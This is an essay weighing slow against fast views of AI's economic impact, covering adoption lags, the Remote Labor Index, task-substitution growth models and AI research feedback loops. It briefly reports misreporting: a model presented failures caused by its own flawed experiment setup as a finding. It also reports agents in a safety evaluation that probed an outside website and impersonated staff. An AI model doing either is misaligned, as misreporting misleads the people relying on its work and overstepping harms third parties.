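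In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David traced how slowly American factories adopted electric power. In 1899 electric motors supplied slightly less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and the share did not reach half until about 1920. In the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's power station opened, manufacturing productivity grew far faster than in the decade before. David credited electrification with about half of the acceleration.

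David attributes the delay mostly to costs and know-how. Old steam plants still worked, so their owners had little reason to scrap them. Power from central stations became cheap only in the 1910s, and architects and engineers had to learn how to design a different kind of factory. Growing industries that were putting up new buildings anyway tended to switch first.

A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps its old procedures is in much the same position as the factory with one big motor. The comparison explains how a technology can be widely available yet economically disappointing for years. But a good part of the forty years electrification took was spent replacing buildings and generating cheap power, and a firm can change its software much faster than its buildings. Electrification makes a lag of decades believable, but we can't predict from one case how long the lag will be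 for AI.

### Why a high test score may not mean useful work

AI can pass the bar exam, the test for American lawyers, but as Narayanan told the World Bank, "Lawyers' job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day." The exam works reasonably well for people because someone who passes it can usually also interview a client or notice that a document is missing. An AI can have the knowledge without those other skills. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) add that designers often build benchmarks to compare new models with old ones, when the economic question is how models compare with people. Designers also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models to do well on the benchmarks.

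Much of the economy's work is done away from a computer, so even AI with very broad computer skills would not cover it. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, almost qualifies. But he points out that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many.

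In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried to get closer to real work by giving AI agents jobs that clients had paid freelancers to do. The index contains 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, they represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or an average of about 25 hours and $600 per project. The agent has to complete the whole project, and human evaluators then compare the result with the professional's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

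When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Poor quality and incomplete work were the most common reasons for failure. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Fable 5 at 15.8%, roughly double the next model's score. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

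A sixteenfold rise in just over a year is strong evidence for the fast view's account of capability. The index uses whole projects that clients once paid for, and the agents of 2025 could do almost none of them. The rise weakens the case that AI would stay good at exams and bad at jobs. Proponents of the slow view can still point out that the index leaves out the client's work. By the time a freelancer gets a brief, the client has decided what to buy, gathered the files and written down the requirements. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that such benchmarks will track usefulness, but that their tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation. A buyer also has to find out which projects are among the 41% that came back good enough, and checking animation or architectural drawings takes time and skill.

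Epoch AI ran a different test, using its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Hong and colleagues graded the results against the standards they apply to human work. The top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

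Some of the failures came from poor judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models, when its own setup had caused them. A commercial client might have spotted an ugly chart at once, but an error like this can reach the conclusions unnoticed.

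Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again found that none of the six met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. This is direct evidence that models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in useful work. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

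On the slow view, these results help explain why a model with very high scores has had modest economic effects so far. If a person still has to find and fix the model's mistakes, the employer saves much less than one would expect from the score. However, the same need for checking could later lead to sudden changes. Epoch dropped one chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. A model could improve steadily for a year without changing how an office works, then become reliable enough that checking its work is no longer worthwhile. Epoch is a small organisation full of people who understand AI, so most employers would probably take longer to notice.

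### How many people use AI, and how much?

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Most used it only occasionally, so it accounted for 0.5–3.5% of work hours. The survey's estimate that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points amounts to assuming that AI makes each hour of work done with it 25% more productive. Even if that assumption is right, AI can do little for the whole economy while people use it for only a few minutes a day.

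The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who ran that survey, found a year later that about 55% of adults used generative AI, and that it was used for 5.7% of work hours. In late summer 2025, just under one in ten American businesses told the US Census Bureau that they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. Employees often use chatbots that their employers haven't built into their operations, which may explain much of the gap between individual and business use. All these figures predate the coding agents of 2026, so they probably understate current use.

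"Deployment is not diffusion," Narayanan and Kapoor write, meaning that people may have access to a capability without using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The episode supports both sides, since most people were slow to adopt a better tool, but a single product change quickly removed the obstacle.

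Broad categories of AI use can also mislead. A survey by the American Medical Association found that a majority of doctors use AI, but that included software that types up dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar complaint about ChatGPT's first 100 million users, who were mostly curious early adopters. They noted that the service apparently took another year to reach 200 million. That slowdown did not last, and more than a billion people now use AI. Their point about depth of use still stands, because hospitals and factories would not work differently if a billion people used AI only to find recipes.

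National statistics have shown little effect from AI so far. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, observed in May that American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. This fits the slow view, but it is weak evidence against the fast view, because proponents of the fast view expect most of the economic change to come after AI has automated its own research.

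Call centres are a better place to look for early effects, since the work is conversation and employers record all of it. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that global call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, though that alone does not show that AI caused it. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who leave find other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Yet the industry association in the Philippines says its contact-centre and business-services firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

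A 5% fall over almost three years is slow for an occupation that many people expected AI to replace first. Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI still cannot do any 2022 job from end to end, not even customer support. But the industry had grown for a decade before it began to shrink, and average figures for the whole economy would not show that reversal.

### Could AI spread faster than electricity did?

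AI reaches people through phones, computers and networks they already have, whereas electricity needed new power stations and wires. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this removes one step, but think it has made diffusion only slightly faster. They believe AI feels more sudden than the internet because a new capability becomes available to everyone at once, and each person has to decide right away whether to use it. In the 1990s, people could put off that decision until computers became cheaper, and many had practised at work by then.

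Cost will not hold AI back for long either. David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling thirteenfold a year, faster than that of any other transformative technology. Cheap AI lets a company run a model several times and compare the answers, which can partly make up for unreliability, but it does much less to help a company that lacks a required legal approval.

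Researchers also dispute which earlier technology is the best comparison for AI. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached only 20% after three. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that their owners may have used them for many more hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response to their essay, argues that smartphones, search engines and social media are better comparisons, and these took off in years rather than decades. It also objects that a survey of adults excludes the AI that businesses build into their own software. This is a serious problem for measuring AI use in hours, and it will grow, because employees won't report the hours that an agent works on its own.

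Revenue is better evidence of demand than the number of users, because customers keep paying only for something they value. By the writer Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. That is very fast growth for such young companies, and it suggests that businesses are doing more than experimenting. But this revenue is still less than a thousandth of world output. Customers could be gaining several times what they pay, or close to nothing if they have not yet worked out how to use AI.

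Another reply is that AI can help with its own adoption, for instance by writing the software that connects it to a company's records, drafting new procedures and training the staff. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that general models do not remove the need for hand-built software, noting that social media recommendation systems can contain around a million lines of ordinary code. But models now write much of that kind of code. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has written about 90% of its own software.

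AI itself probably shortens the delays in its adoption that consist of thinking and writing. A bank that would have spent two years connecting AI to its old systems might now need a few months. But a clinical trial still has to wait for patients to recover or fall ill, and a legislature still has to agree on who pays when an AI makes a mistake. New firms that organise themselves around AI could also overtake slow ones, as some new factories did with electric motors. That may work well in software and marketing, but it is less likely to transform courts or public hospitals, which seldom face new competitors.

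### Can AI advance without waiting for the economy?

AI research happens inside a few companies, which can use their own tools as soon as they build them. They don't need a regulator's permission to have a model write code for an experiment, and their employees understand the technology better than almost anyone. If AI research matters most for further progress, slow adoption elsewhere may not slow capability gains at all. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises the opposing possibility that AGI "can't be developed in an ivory tower."

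Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that AI has to learn from use. That is convincing for driving, medicine or running a business, where it takes time to find out whether a decision was good. It is much less convincing for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer within the laboratory, and where AI has made some of its most dramatic progress. AI research falls in between. Experiments give quick results, but choosing a worthwhile question takes the kind of judgement that the models lacked in Epoch's test. A laboratory's own researchers can teach them that judgement, so it does not have to wait for the models to learn it from use in hospitals or banks.

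Adoption also affects research through funding. AI companies need enormous sums for chips and data centres, and investors might have stopped providing the money if customers had held back. Slow adoption could still restrain research this way, especially if investors lose patience. But given how revenue has grown, it is hard to argue that a shortage of customers is the main limit now.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has effects only once it is deployed. This is true of most economic benefits, since a surgical system can't make operations safer while it sits unused in a laboratory, but not of every harm. In October 2026, AI agents taking part in another organisation's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, according to an incident report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. They reached no private data. Epoch had not deployed these agents,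 so caution about adopting AI would not have protected it.

The argument from adoption therefore gives good reason to expect the wider economy to trail behind what AI can do, by years in many industries and perhaps by decades where the law, physical plant or public institutions must change. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But slow adoption does not firmly limit how capable AI becomes in the meantime, so the argument does not establish that AI will transform the world slowly.

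## Why might the tasks that AI cannot do set the pace of growth?

Even if every firm adopted AI as soon as it worked, the economy might not grow much faster, because the tasks AI cannot do could still limit output. A builder who gets free architectural drawings from AI still needs plumbers, and can finish only as many houses as they can plumb. Economists call such bottlenecks *weak links*, after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

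Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after one part, a rubber seal, failed. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones also points out that office workers now have roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s on their desks. They have not become 100 million times more productive, and the American economy has kept growing at about 2% a year.

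### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described what happens when some industries improve faster than others. Suppose factory workers start producing twice as much per hour while barbers cut hair no faster. Factories can afford higher wages, so barbershops have to raise theirs to keep their staff, and haircuts become expensive compared with factory goods. People still want haircuts, so barbers take a growing share of spending, an effect known as *Baumol's cost disease*. As slow industries make up more of the economy, overall growth depends more on how fast they improve.

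*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies the idea to individual tasks. In the paper's model, automation moves tasks from people to machines. Each newly automated task raises the share of income that goes to the owners of machines. But automated tasks also become cheaper, so the economy spends less on them, which pushes that share back down. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Automation approaches 100%, but growth settles at a steady rate, and workers still earn about two thirds of all income even as their share of the tasks shrinks toward zero.

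In that simulation, machines never take over quite all of the tasks. If they did, output would grow with the number of machines, which investment can increase, and growth would keep accelerating. Aghion and colleagues show that when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, growth explodes only if machines take over all of them. If machines also do all the research, income in the model becomes infinite by a definite date, which means the model has stopped describing a real economy.

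### How high is the ceiling?

Economists usually combine tasks with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (w₁X₁^ρ + w₂X₂^ρ + … + wₙXₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is total output, each X is the amount done of one task, and the weights w add up to one. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. If a task becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, buyers use about σ% less of it relative to the other. At an elasticity of zero, production needs the tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. At an elasticity of one or more, an unlimited amount of any single task would make total output unlimited.

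A simple example is an economy with 100 people and ten equally important tasks, with ten people working on each. AI then makes nine of the tasks free and unlimited. If output requires all ten tasks in fixed proportions, this doesn't raise output by itself, because the tenth task still limits it. Output rises only if the other 90 people move to the tenth task. All 100 people can then do ten times as much of it, so output rises tenfold and then stops growing.

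An elasticity of 0.5 makes ρ equal to −1, so output is one divided by the sum of each task's weight over the amount done. The nine free tasks add nothing to that sum, which is therefore 0.1 divided by the amount of the tenth task. If the displaced people stay idle, that amount is still 1 and output reaches 10. If they all move to the tenth task, the amount is 10 and output reaches 100.

The table gives the ceiling on output, as a multiple of the starting level, for several elasticities. Recent models of AI and growth use elasticities from about 0.3 to 0.6.

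| Elasticity | 90% of tasks free, people don't move | 90% free, people move | 99% free, people don't move | 99% free, people move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 7.2 | 720 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.6 | 32 | 320 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Raising the share of tasks that AI can do from 90% to 99% multiplies output by as much as the first 90% did, so a forecast that AI will soon do "nearly everything" implies very little about growth unless it specifies the share. The elasticity of substitution between tasks matters just as much. If AI does 90% of tasks for free and workers move to the rest, raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.6 increases maximum output about twelvefold.

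The largest numbers are upper limits, not forecasts. They depend on unlimited AI work on every automated task, though chips and electricity cost money. They also depend on a displaced translator being as good at plumbing as a plumber, so a real economy would fall somewhere between the columns for workers who move to other tasks and workers who don't. An upper limit doesn't determine how fast output approaches it. A hundredfold rise spread over fifty years means growth of a little under 10% a year. After that, growth would fall back to the rate at which people get better at the tasks they still do.

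### Slow sectors, experiments and institutions

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who is optimistic about AI in the long run, expects weak links to hold growth down for a long time. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen 2025) starts from Baumol's cost disease. Sectors that are inefficient, run by governments or dependent on subsidies already make up a large part of the economy, and Cowen doubts that they will adopt AI quickly or use it well. If AI makes everything else cheap, these sectors will take up a larger share of spending.

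Cowen adds that better AI makes the other constraints matter more. His list of them, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), includes energy, regulation, data, sluggish institutions and "human stupidity". According to the description of a talk posted on New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley* (2026), he thinks human bottlenecks will limit AI to raising growth from about 2% to 2.5% a year. After twenty years, the economy would be about 10% larger than otherwise, a noticeable gain but far smaller than another industrial revolution would bring.

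Cowen is right that the remaining constraints limit growth more as AI gets stronger. But the argument alone does not establish whether they would start to limit it when output is 10% higher or a hundred times higher. The weak-links argument leads to 2.5% growth only if one also assumes that AI will leave a large share of important tasks to people for decades.

In *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, 2023), Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang argued that AI's hardest problems limit its power to transform the economy. They note that trend growth per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, even with the arrival of steam engines, electricity and computers. They expected major technical hurdles to remain despite rapid progress in parts of AI, and social and economic hurdles to limit its effects even if the technical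 ones were overcome. AI has improved enormously since 2023 without a visible jump in growth, so their economic claim has held up better than their technical one.

Physical experiments, such as clinical trials, are also weak links. Robots could do much of the laboratory work, and better predictions could reduce the number of trials, but a trial that must follow patients for five years would still take that long. Cowen expects that running experiments and gathering data for AI will become two large new categories of work.

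Physical work may take longer to automate than office work. Evolution gave people excellent balance, eyesight and hands, while arithmetic and chess are recent and difficult for us, so the tasks that people find easy are often the hardest for machines, a pattern roboticists call *Moravec's paradox*. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds this into a growth model. In the model, a task is a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that task also does, or if an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. If machines can never do at least one physical bottleneck task, people keep a place in production even with unlimited computing power. This follows from the definition of a bottleneck, so the argument depends on whether any such task exists.

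Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its risks forward, because breaking one link can break the chain. An AI that excels only at software could do little to make a plumber more productive, but it could still help a criminal hack the financial system.

### Why growth could explode

The case for explosive growth uses much the same models but assumes that AI and robots eventually do every task. Labour then becomes *accumulable*, meaning that investment can increase its supply, as it already does for machines.

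*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year, which would double it in under three years. For most of history, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred more to reach 3%. This feedback loop ended around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. AI workers could restore it, because a richer economy would build more of them.

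Davidson also reported evidence against this. In a survey of experts on long-run growth, every respondent was at least 90% confident that growth per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But nobody had asked them about advanced AI or shown them the longer history, so the survey is weak evidence about what AI could do. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain.

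Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that the loop would be strong enough to accelerate growth, even though new ideas get harder to find, if doubling all machines and AI workers raised output by at least 60% before counting any new ideas. Two identical factories with identical workforces should produce about twice as much as one, so this condition is not demanding unless something else, such as land, runs short.

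In another calculation, they left out new ideas and asked how quickly AI workers could multiply. They estimated that enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output would grow by more than 30% a year. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, however, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. Chips get cheaper every year, which helps their case, but the calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies, so it can't show that AI would replace people in physical jobs such as plumbing.

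Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a computer model of AI and the economy, adds investment decisions to this picture. Investors pay for chips and research, more computing power lets AI do more tasks, and some of the extra output pays for more chips. In the model, growth reaches 2 to 20 times its usual 3% a year during automation. GATE assumes that AI can eventually do any task given enough computing power, and that it can do physical tasks without robots. Cowen and Moravec's paradox cast doubt on these assumptions.

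In GATE, growth can become fast before AI automates every task. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that growth could exceed 20% a year once AI could do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it could do somewhere between 50% and 70%. GATE's standard setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6. In the simple task model, automating 30% of tasks at that elasticity can raise output at most about 2.5-fold, enough for five years of 20% growth. Growth after that depends on AI taking over more tasks or on investment in other things.

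Potlogea and Ho then made the model less favourable to growth. They let AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, made investors unsure how much AI could automate, and stopped displaced workers from moving to other tasks. Simulated growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation. The result therefore holds under quite strong frictions, though not every kind. *On Not Feeling the AGI* objects that GATE leaves out regulatory, legal and social barriers, which Cowen expects to cause much of the delay.

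The GATE model also greatly overestimates current investment. Its standard version has the world investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025 and the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that growth figure extremely unlikely and could not fully explain why the model's investment figure is so far above actual spending. They treat GATE as a guide to how the parts of the economy interact, and reject near-certainty on either side of the debate.

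### How serious are the other limits?

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth and judged each one unlikely, or very unlikely, to prevent it. On natural resources, they estimated that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and that cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Those limits would let output rise perhaps a hundredfold even without greater efficiency. These estimates are good evidence against the claim that physical limits are close, but weaker evidence that a country could build power stations fast enough to grow by 30% a year, when China's best single years were around 15%.

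Some people will always prefer a human teacher or therapist. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that 5–10% of today's tasks might have value only if a person does them. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.7, output could still rise a thousandfold or more. Even if such preferences did hold down measured output, they would not limit chip production or military strength.

Regulation is the hardest objection to quantify. Erdil and Besiroglu think governments would struggle to maintain restrictions for decades because AI could bring so much money and military power. Britain once banned exports of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got around the rules and the government repealed them by the 1840s. But those bans were meant to keep technology from foreigners. A country that requires a doctor to approve every prescription can slow automation within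 its own borders without global enforcement.

The possibility they took most seriously was that some tasks, perhaps those needing general-purpose robots, will take far longer to automate than others. If output rose ten-thousandfold over 80 years, growth would average about 12% a year, which is short of 30% but still unprecedented. They doubted that the delay would last longer than 30 or 40 years. They also expected much of the growth to come near the end, because automating the last tasks would remove the last bottlenecks.

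Erdil and Besiroglu see about an even chance of explosive growth this century if AI arrives that can do most or all tasks. Their estimate is lower than their replies to the individual objections might suggest, partly because nobody has tested growth models under such conditions.

### What recent estimates depend on

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points. Both estimates predate the coding agents and research systems of 2026, so they now mainly record what economists thought before those systems arrived.

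The most detailed recent estimate comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They set the elasticity at 0.3 and calculated how much output would rise if AI did particular kinds of work without limit while everything else stayed the same. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so unlimited software would add less than 2%. Unlimited cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would add less than a fifth.

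That calculation assumes displaced workers stay idle. If they could move to the remaining work and do it equally well, the same formula would give a gain of nearly 80%. The calculation also leaves out what people might invent with unlimited software and analysis. Jones and Tonetti address this in a larger model in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation.

They ran the larger model with two rates of machine improvement. If machines improve at the rate they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes in the model then become infinite before 2060, unless people are always needed for some essential tasks. If people must always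 do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people improve.

Weak links slow growth in both cases, but growth differs greatly between them. Jones and Tonetti's fast case would transform the world within a few decades, so quoting only their slow case could misrepresent them as sceptics. They regard the two cases as extremes and expect reality to combine them. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that even the fast case has automation happening too late, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The computer industry is the fastest that Jones and Tonetti measured, but a faster pace may be possible.

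Jones and Tonetti's measurements are also less certain than the precise results suggest. To estimate how many tasks machines had taken over, they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when each was automated. ChatGPT's answers imply that 33% of tasks in American business were automated in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On those figures, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation proceeded at half the rate ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and mark the paper as preliminary.

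Economists disagree about whether bottlenecks prevent explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another 2026 model in which growth can explode despite them if automation advances fast enough. Both sides accept that bottlenecks exist, so whether to expect slow or explosive growth depends more on how long they last.

### Which assumptions can anyone measure?

The slow view is right only if people remain necessary for some essential tasks for decades and other tasks are poor substitutes for those. One way to test substitution is to see how spending on something changes when it becomes much cheaper. Computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3% recently, although the amount of computing power grew enormously. We would expect such a fall if the elasticity of substitution were below one, meaning that computing is a poor substitute for other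 inputs.

How far the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour falls below one is less certain. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates from 0.3 to 0.7, while Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87. In the example where 90% of tasks become free and people move to the remaining tasks, the second range gives ceilings from about 66 times current output to almost 50 million times. All these estimates describe how easily past machines replaced people, and a general-purpose AI may replace them more easily. Firms can also redesign work to avoid a task altogether, as airlines did when they let customers book tickets without a travel agent.

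The fast view depends on AI and robots doing every essential task cheaply enough that the economy can keep adding more of them. Researchers could test this by starting with the work that looks hardest to automate, such as rewiring an old house or caring for a confused patient at night, and tracking what a robot costs per hour of acceptable work. If a robot can rewire a house but costs ten times an electrician's wage, the bottleneck remains. Researchers would also need to know how quickly factories can double their output of such robots, since that limits how fast the new workforce can grow.

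Better data on the steps before full automation would also help. An Anthropic framework for economic scenarios up to 2030 uses the share of tasks that AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it improves each task, and whether it replaces workers or assists them. Surveys and company records can measure all of these. Tracking displaced workers would show whether they become productive elsewhere. The call-centre workers who found other jobs usually took a pay cut, which suggests that the ceilings that assume workers move freely between jobs are too high.

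In Jones and Tonetti's model, the share of income that goes to the owners of machines eventually rises to 100% if machines take over every task and falls to zero if some tasks always need people. But in their slow case, the growth paths look the same for about 75 years either way, so the cost and supply of capable robots should indicate the outcome much earlier.

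## Could AI research speed itself up without limit?

AI research may have fewer weak links than the rest of the economy, because laboratories do most of their work on computers and depend less on physical work such as plumbing. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think AI companies may well automate their own research before most other work. The companies know that work better than anyone, can often measure whether a change has helped, and would gain a large advantage over competitors. Chan's co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

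The feedback loop begins when researchers at an AI company find a way to get the same performance from less computing power. This gain in *software efficiency* lets the company run more copies of its AI on the chips it already has. If the copies can do research, the company gains research effort without hiring anyone. The larger workforce finds further improvements, which allow still more copies. Most recent models, like the *AI 2027* forecast, hold the number of chips fixed to test whether software alone could keep progress accelerating.

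Chan and colleagues estimate how large the AI workforce could be from the roughly ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day. Models use about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person a working day, so the chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Even two million would be far more than the thousands of researchers that the leading companies employ. But the calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

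Diminishing returns slow research down, because researchers find the easy improvements first. For example, they can remove duplicated text from a model's training data only once, and the next gain of the same size takes more work. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has required more and more researchers. Whether AI progress accelerates depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

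### When does each doubling come sooner than the last?

Economists describe this balance with the *returns to research*, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort since the field began doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, researchers have to quadruple the total effort to double efficiency.

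To double efficiency, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. When r is 1, the total has to go from 1 to 2, then 4, then 8, so researchers must add 1, then 2, then 4.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that its monthly effort grows in line with software efficiency. After each doubling, the AI workforce gets through twice as much research per month. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort, and the workforce supplies effort twice as fast, so:

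time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last one

The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes 12.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 16 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Third | 22 | 12 | 7.6 |
| Fourth | 29 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Fifth | 39 | 12 | 4.8 |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. At 1.5, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 58 months, which is impossible for any real process. As software approaches physical limits, r will eventually fall below 1, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

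The formula simplifies research by assuming that it needs no extra chips for experiments, no new data and no human work. It also assumes that doubling the effort in a month doubles that month's progress, that each discovery improves the workforce immediately, and that r never changes.

It also doesn't include the jump in speed that automation itself could bring. Suppose r is 0.7 and efficiency doubles once a year while people do the research. If AI takes over and immediately supplies ten times as much effort, the first doubling takes about five weeks. Each later doubling takes longer than the one before, but the first eight still take just under three years in total and make software 256 times as efficient. The pace then falls back to about one doubling a year. An r below 1 therefore rules out runaway growth, but the first few years could still be very disruptive.

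### How strong is the feedback loop?

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 for three fields of AI research. Ho and Whitfill compared gains in training efficiency with the number of people publishing papers in each field. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90% interval is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields start at 0.73 and 0.38, so r could be above or below 1 in those fields.

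Chan and colleagues use the average across the three fields to calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The average behind this result implies that doubling the number of researchers working at once makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually expect progress to less than double, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If progress is instead proportional to effort, with r still about 1.4, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. That is still very fast, so this assumption matters much less than whether r starts and stays above 1.

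There are good reasons to doubt that it is. Ho and Whitfill's data come from years when companies were also buying many more chips, so some of the progress they credit to research may have depended on those chips. Their estimates also measure how cheaply a company can train a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how cheaply the company can run one. But most estimates leave out improvements companies make after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

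*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises a more basic problem with the usual formula, which treats a better AI as equivalent to more copies of a worse one. By that logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates *capability*, the share of research tasks AI can do, from *efficiency*, the amount of research each chip delivers on those tasks.

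In Tadepalli's model, runaway progress requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, as in the economy-wide models. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22).

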